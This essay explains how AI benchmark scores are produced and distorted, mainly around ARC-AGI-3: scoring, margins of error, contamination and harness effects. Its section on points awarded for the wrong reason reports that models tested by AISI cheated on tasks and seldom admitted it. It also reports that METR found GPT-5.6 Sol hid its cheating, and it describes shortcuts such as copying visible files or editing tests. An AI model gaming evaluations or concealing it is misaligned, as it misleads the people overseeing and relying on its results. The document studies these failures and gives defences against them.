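momom2 objects that the squaring makes the measure informative mainly near human level. A system that improves from ten times the human number of actions to five times goes from 1% to 4% on a level, while one that improves from twice the human number to parity goes from 25% to 100%. Steady progress can therefore look like nothing followed by a sudden leap. But squaring can't explain why models scored below 1% at launch. The testing software stops a model at five times the baseline, so any level it completes is worth at least 4%, and a model that completed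 every level would score at least 4% overall. The early models were mostly failing to finish levels.

Publishing completion and efficiency separately would answer much of this criticism. Zeng and colleagues report both for their system, which ran Claude Fable 5 on the 25 public games. It scored 99.2%, won all 25 games and earned full marks on 19. It used fewer actions than the human baseline in every game, so it must have lost points on individual levels in the other six.

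### Points for the wrong reason

A marker can follow its rule perfectly and still give points for something other than the ability being tested. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and others published in 2025, distinguishes two ways this can happen. A task may be solvable without that ability, or an agent may be marked as passing when it hasn't done the task. According to Caban, a review of ten popular agent benchmarks found each flaw in seven of them.

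In one set of airline booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time. This could happen when, for example, a customer asks for a refund that the airline's rules forbid. The right outcome is an unchanged booking, which is also the result if the agent never replies. Running a do-nothing agent through every task before release would reveal the problem and take almost no effort.

Weak tests are harder to find. Terminal-Bench 2 is a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Each task received an average of three hours of human review, and an AI agent tried to cheat on every one. For *Every Benchmark is Broken*, jonathanpgabor then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate how thoroughly the tests covered each task, and it flagged 15. He judged two of these to be false alarms and lacked the expertise to assess three others. In one task, the agent must recover lost changes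 to a website from the project's history. However, the agent can also see a folder containing the updated files, and the tests check only the final contents, so it could pass by copying the files.

Some agents look for such routes or for the marking itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it takes a shortcut to the goal that the rules ban or that falls outside the task. Every model it checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests attempted it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates between 9% and 14% for four models from OpenAI and Anthropic, over 475 runs each.

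The tester then has to decide how to score those runs. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks without cheating, passes 12 by cheating and fails 28. Its score is 72% if the cheating counts as success, 60% if it counts as failure and 68% if the tester drops those 12 tasks. The choice made a far bigger difference when the independent evaluator METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how cheating attempts were treated, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR didn't consider any of the figures reliable.

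The best defence is to keep the grading out of the agent's reach. For the Erdős conjectures, Adamczewski and Bloom let the model work in one sealed environment and check its proof in another. Only the text of the proof passes between them, so the model can't affect the check by tampering with its own copy of Lean.

Where that isn't possible, someone has to look at what the agent did. ARC Prize publishes a replay of each game alongside a model's ARC-AGI-3 results. A replay can show that a model won by luck or used a trick that skipped the mechanism a level was meant to test. Anyone who has the game can also check the score by rerunning the same actions, because they always produce the same result. The replay can't show why the model made a move or whether it had seen something similar in training. On computer tasks, a transcript of the commands can show that an agent opened a file of answers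 or edited a test.

Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable, because AISI found that models didn't consistently acknowledge attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to hide what it had done, so even a transcript may not be enough, and logs that the agent can't edit are safer.

### The margin of error

A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition with 24% on a hidden set of 120 tasks. Another 120 tasks of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different score, and the standard error estimates how different. If every task is either right or wrong, and success on one is independent of success on another, it is

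√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. Here that gives √(0.24 × 0.76/120), or about 3.9 percentage points. A range of two standard errors either side covers the true average about 95% of the time, so the team's score on an unlimited supply of such tasks could plausibly be anything from 16% to 32%.

Two models that take the same test can be compared more precisely task by task. Suppose model A solves 10 tasks that B misses, B solves 4 that A misses, and they get the same result on the other 106. A leads by 5 percentage points, but their results differ on only 14 tasks. Two equally good models would split 14 tasks at least this unevenly about 18% of the time, so the lead is weak evidence that A is better.

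The formula can understate the uncertainty. Seven of the 68 Erdős conjectures concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairs all have different sums, and Adamczewski and Bloom accept that a single insight might settle all seven. Three more are conflicting answers to one question, so proving any of them would disprove the other two and earn 4.4 points. The formula also gives a standard error of zero when a model solves all 41 problems on a test, though a model that solves 93% of such problems on average would have a 5% chance of solving all 41.

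ARC-AGI-3 awards partial marks, for which the formula gives an upper limit on the standard error. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 55 hidden games with the standard harness, so the standard error of its score is at most about 6.5 points.

Run-to-run variation is the change in score when the same model takes the same test again. It arises because models choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model always solves 20 of 120 tasks, never solves 82 and has an even chance on each of the remaining 18. It averages 24%, and its standard error is 3.9 points as before, but its score typically varies by only about 1.8 points from run to run. Averaging four runs would halve the run-to-run variation but reduce the standard error only to 3.6 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are on the test.

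Repeated attempts at the Erdős conjectures show a similar pattern. GPT-6 Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four. It solved a third in two of four attempts, and two others in one of three attempts each. It failed to solve another 56 in two to five attempts each. The attempts had different budgets and settings, so luck may not explain all the differences in results. Testers avoid repetition because it is expensive. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

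ARC Prize reports the score from a single run rather than an average of several. Its policy limits a run to $10,000, although Astra's best run cost nearly twice that. Using a single run saves money, limits how often the hidden tasks go to an outside company, and matches the human test, in which people got one attempt at each game. It also removes the temptation to publish the highest of several noisy scores.

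One run is usually enough for a rough idea of how well a model would do on new tasks, because repeating it would barely narrow the margin of error. It is less adequate for deciding whether one model beat another by two points on the same tasks, or whether a new setting helped. In those comparisons, the differences between tasks largely cancel out, so run-to-run luck makes up more of the remaining uncertainty. ARC Prize often tests a model at several reasoning levels, which partly substitutes for repeated runs. If the scores rise smoothly with more reasoning, a fluke is less likely than if one setting scores far above its neighbours. Repeating the test a few times with an inexpensive model would give a direct estimate of run-to-run variation, though a leading model might vary more or less.

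## Whether the system had seen the test or trained for it

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it copied from the web, and that text may include test items. Contamination is the exposure of a system to test items or their answers, before or during the test. Overfitting is a broader problem, in which preparing for a test or its format raises a system's score without making it better at other new tasks.

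### Five ways to gain an advantage

The most obvious case is a model whose training data includes the test items and their answers. This can easily happen by accident. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* points out that many leading models have trained on data from the code-sharing site GitHub, which holds the answers to the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, along with programs that solve them. A developer who doesn't know about the overlap isn't cheating, unlike one who adds the answers on purpose and presents the score as a test of reasoning. The score is equally misleading in both cases, because a remembered answer doesn't show how the model would handle a new question.

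Training data can also contain close variants of a test item, such as a translation, a copy with different numbers or a forum discussion of the solution. Rotating the grids of an ARC puzzle and swapping red with blue changes the file but not the rule. Making such copies to get around a filter would be cheating. Closer variants distort the score more. Training on the rotated puzzle is nearly as bad as training on the original, but training on a different problem that uses the same theorem as a test item is legitimate.

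A model with web access may find the answer during the test. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam are public, for example, so a search could turn up the answer key. Whether this is cheating depends on the tester's rules and the purpose of the test, since research includes finding relevant papers but not answer keys. The tester can read the search log to check whether this happened.

Developers also use public items to tune their systems, checking which items a system fails and adjusting it. Public items are meant for this, so it isn't cheating, but it makes scores on them nearly meaningless. To demonstrate this, the ARC Prize foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying human players' moves. Tuning distorts scores on hidden items much less, because an adjustment that helps only with particular public puzzles won't help with new ones.

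Finally, a developer can train a model on huge numbers of lookalike tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do this:

1. A model invents new puzzles in the style of the test.
2. It tries to solve them.
3. A program checks the solutions.
4. The model trains on the reasoning that worked, and the process starts again.

Developers can generate millions of synthetic puzzles, enough to cover most of what might be on the test. Training on them isn't cheating unless the rules forbid it, and it is a sensible way to build a good puzzle solver. The NVIDIA team that won the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 competition relied heavily on synthetic puzzles and published its method. But this kind of training may do the most damage to a test of general ability, because it raises scores on hidden items too and leaves no leaked item to find.

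The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting, and uses the term task-specific overfitting for preparation aimed at particular public games. Its official leaderboard is meant for systems with neither kind of overfitting, but the foundation can't inspect a company's training data, so it has to rely largely on trust and indirect evidence.

### Methods of detection

The most direct method is to look for overlapping text. The developer takes every run of, say, 13 consecutive words in each test item, searches the training data for it, and flags any item with a match. The next step is to compare the model's scores on flagged and unflagged items. If the model solves 80% of the flagged items and 60% of the others, memory may have helped, but the flagged items may also be well-known problems that are both easier and more widely copied.

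Only someone with the full training data can search it for test material, which usually means the developer. Exact matching can also miss paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic variants, according to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026). Searching for shorter matching passages would catch more of these but would also flag ordinary phrases. Developers may also be unable to correct an overlap they find. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, it tried to remove text that overlapped with the tests, but a bug left some in and retraining was too expensive.

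Testers use membership tests to judge from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a passage. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so testers can measure how well it predicts the wording of a test question. Suppose the words of the original question have an average probability of 40%, and those of five careful paraphrases average between 22% and 27%. The higher probability for the exact wording suggests that the model trained on the question. Some membership tests use only the least predictable words, such as an unusual name, because a model is unlikely to predict those without having trained on the text.

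A related test covers a whole benchmark at once. If the organiser published the items in a fixed but arbitrary order, the tester can compare the probability the model gives that order with the probabilities it gives 99 random ones. If the model has never seen the file, the published order would be the most probable of the 100 only 1% of the time. The test fails if the developer shuffled the items before training.

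Both versions require access to word probabilities, which companies often withhold for their best models. Both can also give wrong results, because a formulaic question is easy to predict even if it is new, and training on a passage once may leave no measurable trace. In 2024, Michael Duan and colleagues tried several membership tests on models with known training data and found that most did barely better than guessing.

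Anyone who can run a model can test it on fresh items. The tester writes new questions of the same kind, or changes the names and numbers in old ones, and compares the scores. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems to match GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models showed little difference.

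The new questions have to be as hard as the old ones, and there have to be enough of them. If a model scores 90% on 200 old questions and 84% on 200 new ones, the standard error of the difference is about 3.3 points, so the 6-point drop could still be chance. The organiser also has to keep replacing the questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, mentions LiveBench, a benchmark that limits contamination by taking its questions from recent sources, but a later model may have been trained on those sources.

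In a more unusual test by Song and colleagues, one copy of a model passes a question to another copy, which has to answer from that message alone. In the control condition, the first copy passes on the question as completely as possible. In the noisy conditions, one or more copies each delete some of the information, rewrite the rest and add irrelevant details. The noise should lower the score, or at best leave it unchanged. But on a sample of 100 multiple-choice questions, many models scored higher in noisy conditions than in the control, by varying amounts. Song and colleagues think the rewritten fragments together triggered memories of the test.

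That is possible, but several copies of a model may also add useful reasoning when they rewrite a question, and the control used only one copy. A fairer control would use several copies that passed on the question faithfully. With 100 questions and several noisy conditions, some of the smaller gains could also be luck.

Before releasing a benchmark, the organiser can put the same long random code, called a marker string or canary string, in every file. Honest developers can then remove from their training data any document that contains the code. A tester can also give a model the first half of the code and ask for the rest. A model that completes it has almost certainly trained on text containing the code, but that text may have been a web page about the benchmark with no test items in it. The method also misses copies of the items posted without the code, and a careless or dishonest developer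 could delete the code and keep the questions.

Because all these methods miss so much contamination, finding none is weak evidence that there was none. Suppose half of all models have seen a test, and a detection method catches 30% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If a model passes the check, the chance that it has seen the test falls only from 50% to about 42%. A developer's report of no contamination is hard to interpret unless the developer also reports what it searched for and how often its method catches items planted on purpose.

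### Public, semi-private and private sets

Keeping items secret is more reliable than trying to detect contamination afterwards. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games and 55 fully private ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the semi-private games, which means sending those games to other companies' computers. Only a few trusted parties have access to the fully private games, which ARC Prize uses for its competition. Competition entries run without internet access, so they can't send the games anywhere.

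The semi-private set needs the most protection. ARC Prize requires every company whose models it tests to agree to zero data retention, which means the company doesn't keep the prompts or answers. It turns off web search, mainly because a model could leak a hidden item by searching for it. It also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year so that leaked items lose their importance. If a company targets the hidden items, ARC Prize can remove its results and bar it from future tests.

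Commercial models must also come from companies that earn more than $10 million a month. ARC Prize reasons that paying customers put pressure on a company to make its models good at more than one test. The rule probably discourages models built only for ARC, but a large company can easily train on puzzles as well as on everything else.

ARC Prize acknowledges that some leakage of its semi-private tasks is possible over time, and it often sends them to outside companies when it tests their models. Its results page lists 38 releases from 14 companies between 9 June and 20 November 2026, all with ARC-AGI-2 scores. If testing each release had an independent 1% chance of leaking the tasks, the chance of at least one leak would be about 32%. The real risk could be much lower or higher, since nobody outside a company can check what it deleted. Some developers may also have more access to hidden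 items than others, as OpenAI did with part of FrontierMath.

The private set gives stronger evidence against leaks. *ARC Prize 2026* reports that the best score on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks rose from 24% in the 2025 competition to 91.25% in 2026 (Faisal, 2026). Leaked tasks are unlikely to explain the rise, because the programs run offline and the tasks had limited circulation. Practice on similar puzzles may still explain it.

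### ARC Prize and Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the data retention rule prevented ARC Prize from testing one of the leading models. Anthropic had decided to keep all prompts and outputs from its most capable class of models, which includes Claude Fable 5, for 30 days. According to Claude Help Center's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the policy took effect on 9 June, covered every platform and applied even to customers with zero-retention agreements. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

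Anthropic wanted to keep the data to detect misuse, such as cyberattacks or the use of stolen customer accounts, and wasn't proposing to train on the prompts. But once a company stores a hidden item, its staff might read or copy it, and ARC Prize would have no way of knowing. An exception for Anthropic would also have made it harder to insist on zero retention from other companies. Because ARC Prize refused, readers temporarily had no verified score for a leading model.

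On 12 June, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 worldwide after a US government directive (Tech Jack Solutions, *AI Models News*), so a quick agreement on data wouldn't have helped for long. By September the model was available again. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, and promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the system was ready. In late November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. This arrangement would suit a benchmark organiser well, because the organiser would hold the stored copies of its hidden items.

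ARC Prize now lists scores for Fable 5 of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, but none on ARC-AGI-3. A later model in the series, Fable 5.2, does have an ARC-AGI-3 score. ARC Prize hasn't listed the date or data terms of the Fable 5 run, so it's unclear whether the September offer made the test possible.

### Comparing public and hidden scores

If a system does much better on public items than on hidden ones, it may have memorised the public items or fitted itself to them too closely. In 2024, ARC Prize published both scores for five systems on ARC-AGI-1:

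| System | Public | Semi-private | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's system | 42% | 43% | −1 |
| Icecuber (2020) | 39% | 17% | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 |

Icecuber's public score was nearly as high as that of Greenblatt's system, but it solved fewer than half as many of the hidden tasks. ARC Prize suggested that gaps between public and hidden scores could come from the small number of tasks, contamination, overfitting to the public examples, or unequal difficulty.

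With so few tasks, chance could explain the gaps for the three language models tested on their own. The public set had 400 tasks and the semi-private set 100, so the standard error is about 2.6 points for GPT-4o's 4-point gap and about 4 points for Claude's 7-point gap. Icecuber's 22-point gap is nearly five standard errors, far too large to be chance.

The usual kind of contamination is also unlikely to explain Icecuber's gap, because Icecuber searches through combinations of handwritten operations and isn't a language model trained on web text. The programmer could look at the public tasks while choosing the operations, and may have picked ones that suited those tasks especially well. Some of the gap probably also came from the public tasks being easier.

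Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used GPT-4o to write and refine many Python programs for each puzzle, and his system submitted the most promising ones. GPT-4o may well have seen the public tasks in training, yet the system did no better on them than on the hidden ones. So a contaminated model doesn't always produce a large gap between public and hidden scores. The programs had to reproduce the example grids, which perhaps made memorisation less useful. But the standard error here is about 5.5 points, so the comparison could have missed a real gap of several points.

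ARC Prize now uses the comparison to check outside submissions it has selected for verification. Icecuber would fail the 10-point limit for ARC-AGI-1, and the other four systems would pass.

The 3-point limit for ARC-AGI-2 looks too strict for a single run. Suppose the public and semi-private sets each had 120 tasks drawn at random from one pool, and a system could solve half the pool. Its two scores would be within 3 points of each other only about 35% of the time. The designers matched the ARC-AGI-2 sets for difficulty, which should improve those odds, but a system that had neither seen the test nor trained for it could still exceed the limit.

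The comparison can also mislead in the other direction, because the gap between public and hidden scores shrinks when hidden items leak. Suppose leading models average 60% on the public items and 45% on the hidden ones, and a year later they average 75% and 74%. The scores may have converged because the models stopped overfitting, or because the hidden items leaked and gave the models the same unfair advantage on both sets. ARC Prize therefore treats a narrowing gap as a possible warning of a leak.

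A gap can also narrow without a leak. Models may have got better at the harder items, or they may be near the maximum on both sets. Ten of the 38 recent releases score exactly 98.5% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, so their public scores couldn't be more than 1.5 points higher. Testing on a third, private set would help to tell these explanations apart. If a system's score rose on the semi-private items but not on equally hard private ones, a leak would be the likely cause. But running a commercial model on the private items would expose them, so this check works only for systems that ARC Prize can run on its own machines.

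Even a perfect comparison of scores on public, semi-private and private items wouldn't reveal that a model had trained on similar tasks. Practising on a million similar puzzles would raise its scores on all three sets, so there may be no gap between them.

### What Gemini 3's colour codes show

The best evidence of such practice so far comes from ARC's colour code, which in effect worked as an accidental marker string. Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colours for the numbers 3 and 6, green and magenta, unprompted. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because matching ARC's ten colours to the numbers 0 to 9 at random would give only a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right. Nor did Gemini pick up the code from ordinary computing, where the standard numbering of terminal colours has 2 for green and 5 for magenta.

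This doesn't show that Gemini had seen the hidden tasks. Many public papers and programs use ARC's colour code, so a model could learn it from ordinary web pages. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much overfitting to the first two ARC tests helps models, or tell whether it happened by accident or on purpose.

A model's knowledge that 3 stands for green matters mainly as a sign that it may also have learned which kinds of rule ARC's designers like to use, since knowing the color doesn't solve a puzzle. Researchers could estimate the benefit of this familiarity by giving the model the same hidden puzzles with unfamiliar symbols instead of numbers. If its score fell sharply while people did as well as before, familiarity with the format must have been contributing a lot. If its score stayed the same, the model might still be using learned rules that don't depend on the symbols.

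The same question came up with ARC-AGI-3 within months of its release. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, roughly four times GPT-5.6 Sol's score from two weeks earlier. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format was public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that it used the actual tasks. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 was in a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. Its gains may have been partly specific to ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for Kimi K3 or Fable 5, so it is unclear whether Opus 5 had a larger lead over them on that benchmark.

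### Hidden items unlike the public ones

The designers counter mass practice by making the hidden items different in kind from the public ones. When the two sets are similar, a developer can generate millions of items modeled on the public ones and cover nearly everything the hidden set might contain. The model can then score high without adapting to anything new. If the hidden items depend on ideas that never appear in the public ones, copying the public pattern won't be enough.

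ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, and the public tasks were partly meant for training. ARC-AGI-3 has more than four hidden games for every public one, and their mechanics overlap little with those of the public games. In the foundation's early trials, custom software harnesses built around three public games helped enormously on some other games and not at all on the rest, which suggests that such differences between games matter.

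It may seem unfair to call practice "overfitting" in a machine when we call it "learning" in a person. A student who has worked through a hundred old exam papers will do better on the next one, and we usually say she has learned the subject. The human testers of ARC-AGI-3 also had years of experience with video games and physical objects, and they drew on it when they compared a new game with one they already knew.

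One reply draws on Chollet's emphasis on how efficiently a system learns, since a person doesn't need a million practice puzzles. The foundation compares its ideal test-taker to someone who walks into the testing centre without having heard of ARC-AGI-3. The student's practice is also more useful the further it carries over. The old papers taught her something general if she can solve problems in a new branch of the subject, not just questions in the same format.

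This reply seems right about what a score means, but practice is still useful. Someone who wants a model for a particular kind of work has good reason to prefer one that has practised it a million times. The objection also shows that general education and special preparation differ in degree. A model trained on thousands of varied video games might reasonably count as experienced rather than overfitted, even if some of those games resembled ARC-AGI-3.

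Making the hidden items different from the public ones weakens the comparison between scores on the two sets. A large gap suggests overfitting when the sets are alike, as in ARC-AGI-2, but when they differ by design, it may only mean that one set is harder. This is partly why ARC Prize has to allow a gap of 15 points on ARC-AGI-3. It is therefore difficult to design one pair of sets that makes overfitting harder and also makes it easier to detect.

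The hidden games also share many features with the public ones, including the grid size, the controls and the presence of a goal to find. Developers can invent training games with mechanics that the public set lacks, and with enough variety some will resemble the hidden games. The whole format was new only to models finished before March 2026, the best of which scored 0.5% when the benchmark launched. For later models, at most the individual games are new. Developers could provide useful evidence by disclosing how many grid games a model had trained on, and organisers could do so by testing existing models on a new format before announcing it.

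## How the conditions of the run change the score

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the same 55 hidden games in two harnesses, and the scores differed by 37 points. Both scores are correct, but they measure different things, so a reader who sees only one could easily misinterpret it.

### What is being tested

Every score belongs to a model together with its harness, and the harness can do a little of the work or a lot. Three arrangements are common:

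- The bare model. The software does as little as possible and is the same for every company's models, as in ARC Prize's standard harness.
- The model with its maker's standard software. The tester switches on general features that the company offers to all its customers, such as automatic summaries of long conversations.
- A system built for the test. Engineers add tools, instructions or strategies with the benchmark in mind.

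The Duck, an entry from the research group Tufa Labs, belongs in the last group. ARC Prize describes it as a small open-source language model that treats each game as a coding problem, writing and running Python to solve it. Tufa Labs went on to win the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal. That score reflects the team's engineering as well as the model's ability.

It is hard to confirm that a "bare" model is running without tools. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a model might use its own tools behind the company's interface, where a tester can't see them.

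### What to report about a run

A reader needs to know at least these conditions to interpret a score:

- Harness. This includes the prompt and the version of the software. In June 2026, ARC Prize reworded its standard prompt to invite models explicitly to carry notes forward, as it announced in ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*. Scores from March and July therefore come from slightly different tests, although both used the official setup.
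- Memory. The report should say what the model can still see of its earlier observations, moves and reasoning.
- Tools. ARC Prize leaves tools such as code execution off by default and promises to declare any exception.
- Reasoning effort. Many models have a setting for how much they reason before replying. ARC Prize had little time to test Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 and ran it only at "high", according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), so its 30.2% may not be the best it could do.
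- Limits on tokens and actions.
- Cost, and whether a spending limit cut the run short.
- Number of attempts, and the rule for choosing which result to report.
- Item set, public or hidden.

Action limits can matter more than they seem to. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that ARC Prize's limit of five times the human baseline hardly affects scores, because so slow a win would earn almost nothing anyway. But a model that runs out of actions also loses the chance to play the later levels. Suppose a model matches the baseline on level 1 of a five-level game, needs six times the baseline to work out a new mechanism on level 2, and would then match people on the last three levels. With the limit it scores 1/15, or 7%. Without the limit it would score

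(1 + 2/36 + 3 + 4 + 5) / 15 = 87%

This is an extreme case, and nobody has shown that it happens often. Still, two testers with different limits could disagree badly about such a model.

The number of attempts also affects the score. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) first ran their system with Claude Opus 4.8. They then reran every game that scored below 80 with Claude Fable 5 and kept the higher score. They disclose this rule, so readers can tell that the resulting 99% is not one model's score from a single run.

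### ARC Prize's original rule

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, ARC Prize said that official scores would use no harness. In practice it used a very thin one, which passed each board to the model with a five-sentence prompt and carried the model's replies forward.

The foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the engineers around it. As evidence for the rule, it cited its early trials of harnesses that researchers had built around three public games. On a variant of TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

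The foundation concluded that models could read the boards well enough, since one of them was nearly perfect at TR87 with the right software. It also concluded that specially engineered harnesses could not be used to measure progress towards AGI, because their benefits didn't carry over to unfamiliar games.

The evidence against harness gains carrying over to unfamiliar games is weaker than it looks. TR87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers had worked from, so the 97.1% is a case of a harness helping with an unfamiliar game. BP35 is also among the hardest public games for people, and Opus 4.6 might have failed it with any software.

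The Duke harness let the model run Python code to look up and reorganise the history of its own game. Much of what it added was therefore memory, which became the centre of the dispute four months later.

### OpenAI's two settings

In July, OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores, which seemed puzzling because the model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. Its staff reviewed the attempts and saw the model spend a long time on each move and make little progress. They traced much of the problem to how the official harness handled memory.

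Sol reasons in private text before it gives a short reply. The harness kept the replies but discarded the private text after every action. Suppose that on move 12 Sol works out that a door opens only while the player stands on a yellow tile, and then replies only "left". On move 13 it can see that it moved left but not why, so it has to work out the door rule again.

With retained reasoning, the private text stays in the conversation. A developer switches this on by sending the identifier of the model's previous response with each new request.

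The harness also limited the conversation history to 175,000 characters by deleting the oldest messages, a method called rolling truncation. A board has 64 × 64, or 4,096, cells, so at one character per cell the history holds at most 42 boards. Level 6 of the game vc33 takes a person about 50 actions, so the harness could delete the start of a level before the model reached the end.

OpenAI replaced this with compaction, which summarises the model's long history and continues the conversation from the summary. The summary loses the exact boards but can keep a rule the model learned from them.

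With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also produced about a sixth as many output tokens, presumably because it no longer worked out each game afresh on every turn. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. The headline result combines the two settings, so it doesn't show how much each one helped.

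ARC Prize answered that its official scores used standard settings, without provider-specific features, to keep the comparison fair. The Decoder reports that it is still unclear whether those settings were neutral, because ARC Prize may have reached OpenAI's models through an older type of interface that lacked features available in Anthropic's. If so, the same settings could still have put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

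### Astra's two scores

By September, ARC Prize had added its second official harness, the Provider Adapter, which gives OpenAI's models both retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, always on the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, adapter | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
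| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The well-known scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best from each harness, but the two runs used different effort levels. When both harnesses use the same effort level, the gap ranges from 36 percentage points at max effort to 80 at low effort.

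With the adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference to Astra's score. Even with effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, which TNW notes is 34 points above its best result in the standard harness. Runs with the adapter also cost less at every effort level. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

In the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This could be partly luck, since each figure comes from one run, but 18 points is a large gap for 55 games. With private reasoning switched off, Astra may reason in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. At low effort, it may reason a little in private and then lose that reasoning. If so, the result is further evidence that Astra's main problem in the standard harness was losing its earlier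 reasoning. ARC Prize could check this by comparing the length and content of Astra's notes at the two settings.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* states that it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs went over that limit, at a total cost of about $358,000. Strict enforcement would probably have hurt the standard scores most, because those runs were more expensive.

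ARC Prize decided to publish results from both harnesses from then on, with labels.

### Later models

By late 2026, several models were close to the maximum with the adapter but not without it:

| Model | Provider Adapter | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% or 79% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The higher scores match those on ARC Prize's results page. The standard scores come from Faisal's account of the foundation's December results, except for the 79%, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in November. Small discrepancies are common. For example, TNW noticed that Chollet gave Astra's original standard score as 66% in a post, while ARC Prize's published table listed 62.7%.

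The harness changes which model comes first, whichever figure is right for Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra leads by about 2 points with the adapter, while Fable 5.2 leads by 9 to 11 points in the standard harness. With only 55 games, neither lead is conclusive. But removing the adapter clearly lowers some models' scores much more than others', by about 17 to 19 points for Fable and 48 for Argon, so subtracting a fixed amount can't convert one kind of score into the other.

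The results page makes this harder to see because it gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't name the harness. It lists GPT-5.6's 7.78% and Opus 5's 30.16%, both from before the adapter, in the same column as GPT-6's 99.95%, so a reader comparing them wouldn't know that the harnesses differed.

### Systems built around Claude Opus 5

Outside teams have raised scores by more than the adapter did. In August 2026, Nvidia researchers put Opus 5 in a harness with a supervisor and managed memory, and its score rose from 30% to 100%, according to SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model, is now* (2026).

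Those two figures probably come from different games. The 30% is ARC Prize's result on the 55 semi-private games. Press accounts of the 100% don't say which games were used, but ARC Prize doesn't hand out its hidden games for this purpose. According to a copy of its community leaderboard's rules that falcor84 posted in *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*, outside teams report their own ARC-AGI-3 scores on the public set. So Nvidia almost certainly used the 25 public games. The harness may well have helped enormously, but its effect should be measured against Opus 5's standard score on those same games.

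Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building AI agents, reported a similar result in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. It describes its harness as the same minimal software that developers use every day. The toolkit is general, but the code published around it is not entirely general. That code saves each board to a file, keeps a log of the game, and requires the model to write its next moves to another file in a set format. Its tools come from PRO-LONG, a harness whose developers had helped ARC Prize test ARC-AGI-3.

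The score is almost the same as Astra's, but the conditions were very different:

| | GPT-6 Astra, tested by ARC Prize | Claude Opus 5, tested by Strands Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 99.9% | 99.95% |
| Games | 55 semi-private | 25, the size of the public set |
| Memory | Hidden reasoning and compacted history | Searchable log of the whole game |
| Tools | None | Shell, text search, files and Python |
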